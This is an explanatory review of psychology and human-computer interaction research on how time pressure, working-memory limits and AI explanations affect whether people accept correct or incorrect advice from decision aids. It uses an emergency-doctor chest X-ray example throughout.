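# Time pressure, cognitive load and explanations in decisions made with AI advice

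## Working memory, time pressure and the ways advice can be misused

A decision aid is a tool that advises a person who still makes the decision. Most new decision aids are AI systems, and many show an explanation with the recommendation, such as highlighted parts of an image, a rule, a similar past case or a written rationale. Researchers have often proposed explanations as a way to help users follow good advice and detect bad advice. Whether users can do this depends partly on how much information they can take in and how much time they have.

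Suppose an emergency doctor has forty seconds for a patient's chest X-ray. The screen shows "pneumonia, start antibiotics" above a 100-word paragraph of reasons. Checking the recommendation takes time and effort, with or without the paragraph. A doctor who can't spare them can still go by easier signs, such as the system usually being right and the paragraph being long and smoothly written. Judging by such signs instead of by the content is called superficial processing. The doctor is also under time pressure, which means having, or feeling that one has, less time than one would otherwise take. Time pressure changes how people decide. In the pathology experiment of *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), for instance, 28 participants gave AI advice an average weight of 0.54 with a time limit and 0.48 without.

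### Working memory and cognitive load

Working memory is the small store in which a person holds and combines information while thinking. The best-known figure for its size, seven items, goes back to Miller's 1956 paper *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, which reviewed the limits of memory span and of simple judgments. Miller distrusted the number, suspecting "a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence". The paper's more durable idea was that people can remember more by recoding several items into one larger unit, a chunk.

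Cowan (2000), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, put the limit at three to five chunks, about four on average. The estimate comes from experiments that keep people from grouping or rehearsing the material, for example by having them repeat a single word while they watch. Cowan defines a chunk as a set of concepts that are strongly associated with one another and much more weakly with anything else in mind. The letters "fbicbsibmirs" are twelve items to most people, but four to someone who spots FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS. Some psychologists dispute the figure, arguing that the real limit is elapsed time or that each type of material has its own limit. For explanations, the exact number matters less than the fact that what counts as a chunk depends on the reader's knowledge. A radiologist may hold "right lower lobe consolidation" as one chunk where a first-year student needs three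 or four, so word count alone cannot show whether a reader can hold an explanation in mind.

Cognitive load is the demand that a task and its presentation place on working memory at a given moment. The term belongs to cognitive load theory, which educational psychologists developed from the 1980s onward to improve teaching. *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design* (Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas, 2019) describes the theory's current form. Intrinsic load comes from the task and depends on how many elements a person must relate to one another at once, given what that person already knows. Extraneous load comes from the presentation. If the paragraph mentions "the opacity in zone 3" and the doctor has to look for zone 3 on another screen, the search adds extraneous load.

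The theory also includes germane load, the effort spent on understanding. In 1998 Sweller and colleagues treated it as a third kind of load, which replaced any extraneous load that a better layout removed. This implied that total load would stay the same after such improvements, but many experiments showed it falling. They now treat germane load as the working memory a person devotes to the task itself, and no longer add it to the total.

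An explanation can increase or reduce cognitive load. A shaded patch on the X-ray may save the doctor a search, while a paragraph adds statements to compare with the image. The effect also differs between readers. In teaching, guidance that helps novices becomes less useful as they learn and can eventually hinder them, which Sweller and colleagues call the expertise reversal effect. But all this evidence comes from teaching and training, where the outcome is what people learn. Only experiments with decision aids can settle whether it applies to a doctor accepting or rejecting a recommendation.

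### Measuring load

Researchers usually measure load by asking people to rate it. NASA-TLX, the Task Load Index that NASA developed for aviation, uses six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand, effort, frustration and the person's own performance. In the original version, each person also compares the scales in pairs, and those choices set each scale's weight in the total. Many researchers skip this step and average the ratings. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, surveyed 550 studies, 29 of which compared the two methods and found no consistent advantage for either. Hart also doubted that anyone could yet name a "redline", a score above which load is too high. For a doctor with forty seconds to decide, the separate scales are more informative than the total, because a deadline can raise the total through temporal demand alone, even if the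 thinking is no harder.

Researchers can also measure cognitive load without asking people about it. In a second-task test, the person responds to an occasional signal while doing the main task, and slower responses suggest that the main task is using more capacity. Researchers also record the brain's electrical activity (EEG) or pupil size. But a second task adds load of its own, and Sweller and colleagues think the physiological measures still need much more research.

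Measures of cognitive load can also conflict. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026), 20 computer science students read six pieces of Java code, three of them with Google's Gemini chatbot available. Every few seconds, a small motor on the arm or shoulder buzzed and the student pressed a button. Responses were 12.7% slower during reading when the chatbot was available. They were still 6.9% slower in the quiz that followed, although students could no longer use the chatbot. Neither NASA-TLX workload ratings nor quiz scores differed significantly, and the scores were close to the maximum either way.

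The measures may have disagreed partly because the students rated their load from memory after the quiz, while the button tracked load as it changed. A sample of 20 could also have missed a modest difference in the ratings. But Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2015) had already found a similar pattern in *The Psychometrics Of Mental Workload*. Various measures each worked acceptably on their own but corresponded poorly, and the researchers urged particular caution about judging a single operator. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, reviewed the theoretical and methodological problems with using the questionnaire in human-computer interaction research. A finding that an explanation "adds no load" may therefore hold for ratings but not for reaction times.

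### Time and load in one budget

The effects of a deadline and a complex explanation are easy to confuse because both raise cognitive load, the first by cutting the time available and the second by adding work. Herm (2023), in *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load*, describes load as the number of items a person processes within a limited period, so it rises with either more items or less time.

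Suppose the doctor reads four words a second and has 40 seconds to decide. Reading the 100-word paragraph takes 25 seconds, which leaves 15 for the X-ray. Either cutting the deadline to 30 seconds or lengthening the paragraph to 140 words would leave only five seconds for the X-ray.

A doctor with time to spare can work through a long argument on a screen a few elements at a time and go back after losing track. A deadline removes that option. Pressure may also reduce working memory capacity. Sweller and colleagues discuss a model in which stress and uncertainty compete with the task for that capacity. If so, a hurried doctor would have less time and process less information per second, and an experimenter who adds a deadline may be changing cognitive load as well as time.

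### Four outcomes and two ratios

The advice is either right or wrong, and the person either accepts or rejects it.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| Advice is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

The simplest measure of overreliance is the share of wrong recommendations that a person accepts. It has a weakness. If the doctor would have made the same mistake alone, the case still counts as overreliance, although the advice changed nothing. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, dealt with this by asking for an answer before showing the advice and for a final answer afterwards. This order is "own answer first"; in the "advice first" order the recommendation appears together with the question. Having both answers allows two ratios:

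- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right, the share in which the person switches to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong, the share in which the person keeps the right answer.

Here are 20 invented decisions, each between antibiotics and no antibiotics. The last two columns give the number of correct final answers, first with recommendations alone and then with an added paragraph that makes every recommendation more convincing, whether it is good or bad.

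| First answer | Advice | Decisions | Right at the end, no explanation | Right at the end, persuasive paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Wrong | Right | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Right | Wrong | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 20 | 14 | 14 |

Without an explanation, the doctor corrects three of six errors (RAIR 50%) and keeps three of four right answers (RSR 75%). Overreliance is 50% (three of six wrong recommendations), but in two of those three cases the doctor had already made the error. Underreliance is about 21% (three of 14 right recommendations). With the persuasive paragraph, RAIR rises to 83%, RSR falls to 25% and overreliance rises to 83%. The final score is 14 out of 20 both times, so accuracy alone doesn't reveal the paragraph's effect.

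Real experiments show milder versions of this. In 2023 Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, with AI advice that was wrong on half of the 16 reviews. Highlighting the words behind each prediction raised RAIR from 30% to 39%, at the edge of statistical significance, while RSR barely changed (72% and 69%). So people accepted more of the right advice but got no better at rejecting wrong advice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced a higher RAIR than highlighted features did, but a lower RSR than no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised appropriate reliance overall by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%).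 The explanations' effect on acceptance did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. When most advice is right, accepting more of it across the board improves the overall score even if people get no better at telling good advice from bad.

Calculating RAIR and RSR requires people to give their own answer before they see the AI's advice. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, ten used RAIR, nine used RSR and 20 asked for the person's own answer first. Requiring a first answer is also a form of cognitive forcing, an interface feature that makes the user think before accepting advice. The emergency doctor sees the recommendation together with the X-ray, so experiments that collect an answer beforehand may understate overreliance in that setting.

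### Kinds of explanation

Herm uses a classification into five types, by the question each one answers. Most concern a single case; the "how" type covers the model as a whole. For the chest X-ray they might look like this:

- Why (highlighted features): a shaded patch over the lower right lung.
- Why not (contrast): "Not heart failure, because the heart is of normal size."
- How to (counterfactual): "Without this shadow, the recommendation would be no antibiotics."
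- What else (examples): three earlier X-rays that the system also labelled pneumonia.
- How (an account of the whole model): a chart of the features that count most across all patients.

Language models have made another form of explanation easy to produce, the written rationale, such as "The one-sided shadow and the fever together point to pneumonia." A rationale can contain any of the five types, and it may have little to do with how the system reached its recommendation. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) obtained its rationales by asking ChatGPT to explain in under 50 words why a review was genuine, or why it was deceptive, so the request already contained the label. A model prompted this way produces a justification for the label it is given, and it can do so even when the label is wrong.

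### The question and four views

An added explanation can help a person catch a wrong recommendation, but it can also go unread, use up time or simply make the advice more convincing. Researchers have given four main, partly overlapping accounts of when each happens.

One view of why people follow wrong advice even when it comes with an explanation is that explanations overload readers, who then treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the advice is good. Another is that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, and use an explanation when it makes checking easy enough. A third is that people do not engage with explanations unless something makes them, though this may vary with need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. A fourth is that explanations rarely contain the information needed to check the advice,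 so even a careful reader with plenty of time could not use them to find the error.

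## How people decide when time or attention runs short

The four views differ on explanations, but all build on older psychology research about what people do when they can't consider everything. Most of that work dates from the 1970s to the 1990s and concerns gambles, recorded speeches and early computer tools.

### Speeding up, skipping and switching

Every method of choosing takes some effort and gives some accuracy. *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1986) used this idea to predict how people change methods when time is short. The work appeared as a journal article in 1988 and became the standard account.

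Suppose the emergency doctor has decided on antibiotics and must pick one of three drugs. The doctor scores each drug from 0 to 10 on four attributes.

| | Works on the likely bacteria | Few side effects | Easy to give | Quick to obtain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 9 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Drug B | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Drug C | 4 | 9 | 8 | 6 |

Full weighing means multiplying each score by the importance of its attribute, adding up the results for each drug and choosing the drug with the highest total. The shortcut, which psychologists call the lexicographic rule, is to choose the drug that scores best on the most important attribute and ignore the other attributes. If that attribute is effectiveness, someone using the shortcut picks drug A after looking at three scores instead of 12.

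Whether drug A is the right answer depends on the weights. If effectiveness counts for 70% and the other attributes for 10% each, the totals are 7.4 for A, 7.2 for B and 5.1 for C, so both methods give A. If the weights are 40% and 20% each, the totals are 5.8, 7.4 and 6.2, so B is best and the shortcut gives the worst of the three. A scores two points higher than B on effectiveness but 12 points lower on the other attributes combined. At the second set of weights, those differences are worth 0.8 and 2.4. When the other three attributes are equally important, the two methods give different answers whenever effectiveness counts for less than two-thirds of the total.

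Payne and colleagues first compared ten such methods in a computer simulation. They measured effort by counting elementary steps, such as reading a value or adding two numbers. They scored accuracy on a scale where 0 was choosing at random and 1 was full weighing without a time limit. Full weighing took 160 steps on average, and the shortcut took 60. The shortcut's accuracy was 0.90 when the attributes differed widely in importance, but just under 0.70 when they were similarly important.

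With a limit of 50 steps, full weighing scored 0.12 to 0.28, depending on the type of problem, and the shortcut scored 0.47 to 0.60. Full weighing finishes with one option before it starts on the next, so it may not have looked at some options at all when time runs out. The shortcut looks at every option at least once. In one type of problem, where the attributes were about equally important, adding up the scores and ignoring the weights beat both methods, reaching 0.72 under the same limit.

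The researchers then tested whether people make similar changes. Sixteen students at Duke University each made 40 choices among four gambles, which paid between one cent and $9.99 depending on which of four outcomes occurred. The screen hid the 20 probabilities and payoffs behind boxes that opened only while the mouse pointer was on them, so the computer could record what each student looked at, in what order and for how long. Half of the choices had a 15-second limit. In a second experiment, ten students did the same task with a 25-second limit.

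| | No limit | 15 seconds | No limit | 25 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes opened per choice | 35.0 | 16.7 | 37.3 | 23.2 |
| Seconds per box | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Share of time on the most likely outcome | 37% | 40% | 31% | 33% |
| Search order (+1 option by option, −1 attribute by attribute) | −0.22 | −0.28 | about 0 | about 0 |

With 25 seconds, the students mainly worked faster and opened fewer boxes. With 15 seconds, they also concentrated more on the most likely outcome and moved slightly towards comparing all the gambles on one outcome at a time. From this, Payne and colleagues suggested that people first speed up, then look at less, and only then switch methods.

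The evidence for the last step is weak. The change in search order was small and just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), even though the test treated 640 choices by only 16 people as almost independent. The order of the steps comes from comparing two small groups, and nobody observed the same person going through them as the time limit shrank. However, Rieskamp and Hoffrage (1999) found a similar change in a different task. People under time pressure looked at less information and searched more by attribute.

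The deadline reduced accuracy less once students had practised. In the first half of the session, students with 15 seconds scored 0.33, against 0.63 without a limit. In the second half, the deadline had no measurable harmful effect, with scores of 0.63 with the limit and 0.61 without it. Practice also seems to protect some skills in emergencies. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated cardiac case in which highly stressed paramedics still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps, but communicated less well and later remembered less of the case.

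People don't always adapt well to time pressure or notice when being careful costs more than it earns. In the experiments in *When time is money*, every moment spent deciding had a cost, and people who aimed for accuracy had a lower expected payoff than people who aimed to save effort.

### Judging a message by its cues

A written explanation is more like an argument than like a table of scores. Social psychologists have separately studied how people respond to arguments they are unable or unwilling to think through.

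Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model describes two routes by which a message can change someone's mind. On the central route, people think about the arguments, which the model calls elaboration. On the peripheral route, they rely on a cue, such as who is speaking, and may barely consider the arguments. People are more likely to take the central route if they are able and motivated to think.

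Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model similarly distinguishes systematic processing, which means examining the content, from heuristic processing, which means applying a simple rule such as "experts are usually right" or "many reasons make a good case". Chaiken put more emphasis on the two happening together, as when trust in a source affects how a person reads an ambiguous argument. In the model, people stop thinking once they feel confident enough, and a cue alone may make them that confident. When applied to decision aids, the term "superficial processing" covers both the peripheral route and heuristic processing.

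In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) played 145 University of Missouri students a recorded proposal to require students to pass an exam in their main subject before graduating. They manipulated motivation by leading half of the students to believe the change could come the next year, and so affect them, and the others to believe it would come in ten years. They attributed the proposal either to a high school class or to a commission chaired by a Princeton professor. The arguments were either strong, with statistics and other data, or weak, with quotations and anecdotes.

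The table gives the average attitude to the exam on a standardised scale. Students who heard no message scored −0.18.

| Source and arguments | Change next year | Change in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, strong | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Commission, weak | −0.38 | 0.25 |
| High school class, strong | 0.61 | −0.12 |
| High school class, weak | −0.58 | −0.64 |

When the exam could affect the students, strong arguments raised agreement by an average of about 1.1 points over weak ones, while the commission as the source raised it by only about 0.1 over the high school class. When the exam could not affect them, the source had the larger effect, about 0.7 points compared with about 0.3 for the arguments. The students had the same time and heard the same recordings, so the difference came from how much reason they had to care.

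Every version used in this experiment contained eight arguments and was the same length. Chaiken had found in 1980 that six arguments persuaded involved listeners more than two did, but Petty and colleagues pointed out that people can count arguments without judging them. The same problem arises with decision aids. If a long explanation persuades more people than a short one, either its content or just its length may have convinced them.

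Students for whom the exam mattered remembered no more of the arguments than the others did, and how much students remembered was almost unrelated to how much they agreed. So a doctor who can repeat an explanation afterwards has read it, but may never have judged whether it was any good.

Distraction makes people less able to think about a message but leaves their motivation to do so unchanged. In *Distraction Can Enhance or Reduce Yielding to Propaganda*, Petty, Wells and Brock (1976) had students listen to a message while noting where on a screen an X flashed up. Distraction made strong arguments less persuasive and weak arguments more persuasive, because students with less attention available missed both the merits of the strong arguments and the flaws in the weak ones. Giving distracted people more time to think about a message can make them respond to the strength of its arguments again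 and rely less on their mood.

If explanations work the same way, time pressure should narrow the gap between good and bad ones, making sound explanations somewhat less convincing and poor ones somewhat more so. The persuasion experiments can't show whether this leads to more mistakes, because they measured attitudes to a university exam, which can't be correct or incorrect.

### Staying close to the first figure

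Some advice comes as a number, such as an 80% probability of pneumonia. People's estimates tend to stay close to a figure they have just seen, even an irrelevant one, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) describe spinning a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asking them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

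They also gave two groups of students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order, while the correct answer is 40,320. Students had time to multiply only the first few numbers and had to guess upwards from that result. Both groups adjusted too little, and the ascending group's estimates were lower because its first few numbers gave a smaller product.

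Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that people start from the anchor and adjust too little. Suppose the doctor sees the aid's estimate of 80% and has four findings to consider, each of which should lower the estimate by ten points. The doctor would reach 40% after considering all four, but with time for only one would stop at 70%, close to the aid's figure, without having judged that figure to be right. Epley and Gilovich (2006), in *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, found that people tend to stop adjusting at the first value that seems plausible, unless they are able and willing to look for a better one. A deadline makes people less able to keep looking.

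But people in those experiments came up with the anchors themselves, whereas a decision aid supplies the figure. A supplied figure can also influence people by bringing to mind evidence that agrees with it. The doctor who reads "80%" may look for signs of pneumonia first and find some. In that case, extra time helps only if the doctor spends it looking for evidence against the figure, and an explanation that lists only supporting findings would make this harder.

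The point at which a person sees the advice may matter as much as the total time available. Hou and colleagues summarise earlier studies in which people relied more on AI suggestions when they had little time to observe beforehand, and accepted them less blindly when they had enough time to decide afterwards. Someone who has already formed an opinion has a starting point besides the AI's suggestion, which is one reason to ask users for their own answer first.

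### What people do with the effort an aid saves

If people cut corners because thinking takes effort, a tool that does some of the thinking might help them decide more carefully. Designers of early computer decision aids assumed that it would. Todd and Benbasat tested this assumption with programs that did some of the calculating, remembering and tracking involved in choosing among options but didn't recommend any of them.

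*The Use of Information in Decision-Making* (Todd and Benbasat, 1992) reports two experiments in which people thought aloud while they chose, some with a decision aid and some without. Those with the aid used no more information than the others. They seemed to use the aid to save effort. *An Experimental Investigation of the Impact of Computer Based Decision Aids* (Todd and Benbasat, 1991) supports a similar conclusion with three experiments in which the aids helped with different parts of the work. People changed their strategy to suit the aid, in whatever way reduced effort.

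Todd's 1988 thesis, *An experimental investigation of the impact of computer based decision aids*, reports two experiments in which people chose with or without a computer aid. They had five or ten options in the first experiment and ten or twenty in the second. In the second, almost everyone with the aid used elimination by aspects, which means dropping every option that falls short on the most important attribute, then on the next, until one is left. People without the aid mostly set a minimum for each attribute and looked for an option that met them all. The aid moved people from one shortcut to another, because both methods avoid full weighing, in which a strength on one attribute can make up for a weakness on another.

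For the third experiment, Todd changed the aid to give more help with a method that adds up the differences between options and less help with elimination. There was some evidence that people then used the more thorough method, provided the aid made it easy enough. Todd and Benbasat later generalized this into a rule that an aid should improve decisions if it makes the more accurate strategy at least as easy as the simpler one.

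Chu and Spires (2000) objected that saving effort is not enough to change a person's strategy, and argued that researchers must also consider the quality of the decision each strategy leads to. This is close to Payne and colleagues' original idea. It means that a designer can try to change behaviour by making careful work easier or by giving people more reason to want a good decision.

Unlike Todd and Benbasat's programs, modern decision aids put a recommendation on the screen, and the user's easiest strategy is to accept it. Even with an explanation, checking the recommendation usually takes more effort. The doctor can accept "pneumonia, start antibiotics" in a second, so a paragraph that cuts the time needed to check it from 60 seconds to 40 may change nothing. If a shaded patch cuts that time to five seconds, checking becomes a realistic option.

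### When a shortcut is an error

Gigerenzer, Rieskamp and others argue that people under pressure can use shortcuts and still decide well. They study fast and frugal heuristics, simple rules that ignore most of the available information and often do as well as weighing all of it. The best known is take-the-best, which is similar to the shortcut in the drug example. To judge which of two cities is larger, a person checks the most reliable cue first, perhaps whether a city is the national capital. If the cue favours one city, the person picks that city and stops. Otherwise the person moves on to the next cue.

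Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1999), in *How Good Are Simple Heuristics?*, compared take-the-best with multiple regression, a statistical method that weighs every cue, on 20 sets of real data. On the cases the methods had learned from, regression was right 77% of the time and take-the-best 75%. On new cases, take-the-best was right 71% of the time and regression 68%, although take-the-best used an average of 2.4 cues and regression used 7.7. Regression had fitted its weights partly to chance patterns in the first sample that did not recur in the new cases.

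Ignoring information can be the best policy when thinking takes effort. Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2022), in *Modeling Human Behavior Part II*, describe a model that penalizes every mental step and calculates when to stop. When little was at stake and one outcome was much likelier than the others, the model used take-the-best without being programmed to. When more was at stake, longer deliberation was worthwhile. The choices of 200 online participants matched these predictions.

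The students at Duke also seemed to recognize when a shortcut was safe. They searched far more by attribute when one outcome was much more likely than the rest (−0.37 on the search index) than when the outcomes were about equally likely (−0.12). This difference was several times larger than the one the deadline produced. It is also better evidence of good judgment, because a deadline may force people to use a simple method, but nothing forced the students to respond to the probabilities.

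So a shortcut is an error only if the information it leaves out would have improved the decision enough to justify the extra time and effort. In the drug example, a doctor who looks only at effectiveness loses nothing if effectiveness counts for 70%. If it counts for 40%, the doctor loses 1.6 points on the ten-point scale, and whether that matters depends on what else the doctor could have done with the time.

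The same condition applies to accepting advice without checking it. Suppose an aid is right about antibiotics in 90 of 100 cases. A doctor who always follows it gets 90 right. A second doctor checks every recommendation, catches five of the ten wrong ones and mistakenly rejects three of the right ones, so she gets 92 right. A third also checks them all and catches five, but rejects eight right ones and gets only 87. Skipping the check is therefore an error for a doctor who can check as well as the second, if two more correct decisions in 100 justify the time, but it is the better policy for a doctor who checks like the third.

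Cues need the same scrutiny. The aid's record is a reasonable basis for accepting its advice in general, but it can't show which ten recommendations are wrong. An explanation's length and fluency could help identify them only if they differed between right and wrong advice. If the aid writes equally smooth paragraphs for both, a doctor who takes smoothness as a good sign will accept wrong recommendations as readily as right ones. Even the aid's record can mislead when a patient is unlike those in the record.

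## The view that explanations overload readers and act as a cue

An explanation might lead a hurried person to accept wrong advice in two ways. The overload claim is that reading it uses time and working memory the person needs for the case itself. The cue claim is that even if the person stops reading or never starts, the presence of an explanation on the screen may suggest that the system is competent.

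Together, these two ideas make a strong case that even accurate and relevant information can make decisions worse. If the emergency doctor reads the whole 100-word paragraph, 15 seconds remain for the X-ray, and a sign that the advice is wrong is easy to miss. If the doctor stops after the first line, more time remains for the X-ray, but the doctor also has an apparent reason not to check the advice. Both reactions are understandable. A colleague who can justify a diagnosis is more likely to be right than one who can't, so it is natural to take reasons as a good sign. This habit becomes unsafe with a language model, which can write a fluent paragraph for any answer, including a wrong one.

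### Evidence for overload

The best-known evidence is *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). In the first of its four experiments, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments online, and about 1,000 of these people had help from a statistical model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and everyone with the model saw essentially the same predicted price. The model used either two of the facts or all eight, and people saw its prediction either with or without its formula.

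The two-feature formula was $350,000 per bathroom plus $1,000 per square foot, minus $260,000, and it worked fairly well for ordinary apartments. To create a large error, the researchers made up an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives a price of $1,516,000, and $700,000 of that comes from the two extra bathrooms.

People who could see the formula stayed closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't, so seeing it made them worse at correcting the model's biggest mistake. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-feature model's formula were the best at predicting the model's prices, but they followed those prices no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model without its formula. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, had similar results.

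Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people overlooked the odd mix of rooms because they were busy with the formula. In the third experiment, about 1,000 people estimated every price before they heard of any model, and seeing the formula then did no measurable harm. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula were again worse at correcting the error than people who didn't, but with it the two groups did about equally well.

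These results show that the formula can make an error harder to notice, but overload may not be the reason. The two-feature formula contains only three numbers, which is within Cowan's estimate of what people can hold in mind. If capacity were the problem, the error should have been much harder to notice with the eight-feature formula, but the number of features made little difference. The number of features mattered more for ordinary apartments, where an unplanned analysis found that people who saw the eight-feature formula made the least accurate estimates.

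Distraction would explain the missed error at least as well as overload, since a formula about bathrooms and floor area gives people no reason to look at the number of bedrooms. The formula may also have made the high price look justified. A warning about the rooms would help in either case.

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied which kinds of complexity slow readers down. They invented aliens with their own diets and illnesses so that nobody could use outside knowledge. They explained each recommended meal or medicine with a set of if-then rules. Participants used the rules to predict a recommendation, check one, or work out whether a changed fact would alter the answer. The researchers recruited 900 people and analysed data from the 367 who passed the practice questions.

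Among correct answers, each newly defined concept added about six seconds to the response time. Each extra line added about one second, and this effect was statistically reliable in just one of the two settings. Repeating a condition in several rules had no reliable effect. People also answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept each time instead of naming it and defining it separately, even though this made the lines longer. Lage and colleagues suggest that the separate definitions made the rules harder to scan. A short explanation full of new terms can therefore take more time to use than a longer one in familiar words.

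None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. Participants had no deadline and were told to put accuracy before speed, so they could make up for a harder explanation by taking longer. The doctor has only 40 seconds, and if the same figures held in the emergency room, five unfamiliar terms would take up 30 of them. But the alien experiments can't show whether people would accept more wrong advice under that time pressure, because participants only had to check whether a recommendation followed from the rules, not whether the rules were good.

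Herm's 2023 experiment is evidence against a simple version of the overload claim. Herm recruited 271 medical students and analysed the answers of 246. Each student judged six chest X-rays for COVID-19, one without an explanation and one with each of the five types of explanation, and rated the mental effort from 1 to 7.

| Explanation | Median effort | Average seconds | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
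| None | 6 | 72.6 | 49% |
| How (whole model) | 5 | 51.7 | 55% |
| How to (counterfactual) | 5 | 49.8 | 65% |
| What else (examples) | 4 | 60.1 | 68% |
| Why not (contrast) | 3 | 38.9 | 81% |
| Why (highlighted features) | 2 | 34.5 | 87% |

The task felt easier and took less time with every type of explanation than with none. If explanations always added to the load, the first row, with no explanation, would have the lowest effort rating instead of the highest. The differences between the types do support a narrower claim, that an explanation can take so much work that it saves the reader little. The explanation of the whole model was barely less tiring than no explanation, and accuracy rose by only six percentage points.

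Much of the students' improvement may have come from trusting the explanations, so their success does not show that they could have caught a mistake. Without an explanation they were right 49% of the time, no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question, and people who can't read an X-ray themselves can hardly tell when an explanation of it is wrong. Herm did not measure how often students accepted wrong advice, but points out that short task times could be a sign of overreliance.

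### Evidence for the cue

The idea that a reason can persuade people without any content goes back to a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues. A researcher approached 120 people at a library photocopier and asked to go first. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed to a request with no reason, 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing.

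This is weak support for the cue claim. The near-identical figures are for a small favour, and people let a stranger go first mostly out of manners. The people at the copier also heard the whole reason, so even if they didn't think about it, they weren't influenced by a reason they never took in.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested the same idea with software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, which is also the source of these figures for Langer's experiment. Thirty people used a mock nutrition app to plan meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw empty ones, such as a statement that the app needed personal details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten saw real ones, which described the calculation and gave the system's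 certainty.

| | No explanation | Empty | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Because the groups were so small, Eiband and colleagues described the results without testing them statistically. The supposedly empty explanation also gave people a reason to follow the advice, telling them that they would reach "the best result with the recommendation" since the algorithm had calculated it. The four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, and three who refused it said they knew the app promised a better result. So at least seven of the ten had taken in the message rather than just reacting to the presence of an explanation, though they may have believed a poor reason.

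Other experiments have found that people notice bad explanations. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, showed people a system that classified images. When its explanations made little sense to a human, people thought the system was less accurate than it was. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. People who received bogus explanations, which sounded plausible but did not reflect how the AI had reached its prediction, were less likely to follow the AI than people who saw no explanation.

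Even a genuine explanation can reduce trust. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) studied software that plans its actions from beliefs, desires and intentions. People who saw full explanations trusted the system less than people who saw none. Trust was higher when the explanation covered why the system chose one action instead of another than when it was a full one. The researchers suspect the full explanations were too long or complex, which would fit the overload claim. But if the mere presence of an explanation signalled competence, the full ones should have raised trust too.

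### More acceptance of right and wrong advice

An explanation that worked only as a cue would make people accept more advice, whether right or wrong. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found roughly this pattern in experiments with 1,626 people. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered reasoning questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone, so that blindly following it would gain little. Everyone with AI help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation.

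On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they reached 89% without an explanation and 88% when the AI highlighted the words behind its answer. Explanations did not significantly change overall accuracy in any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and law school questions, people did better with explanations when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Later work, such as *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, is consistent with this.

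The exception was book reviews, where people did 5% better on the cases the AI got wrong when they saw an explanation of its answer than when they saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these mistakes were obvious to most people, who may then have learned to rely on the AI less. So explanations don't always make the AI's errors harder to notice, at least when people already know the right answer.

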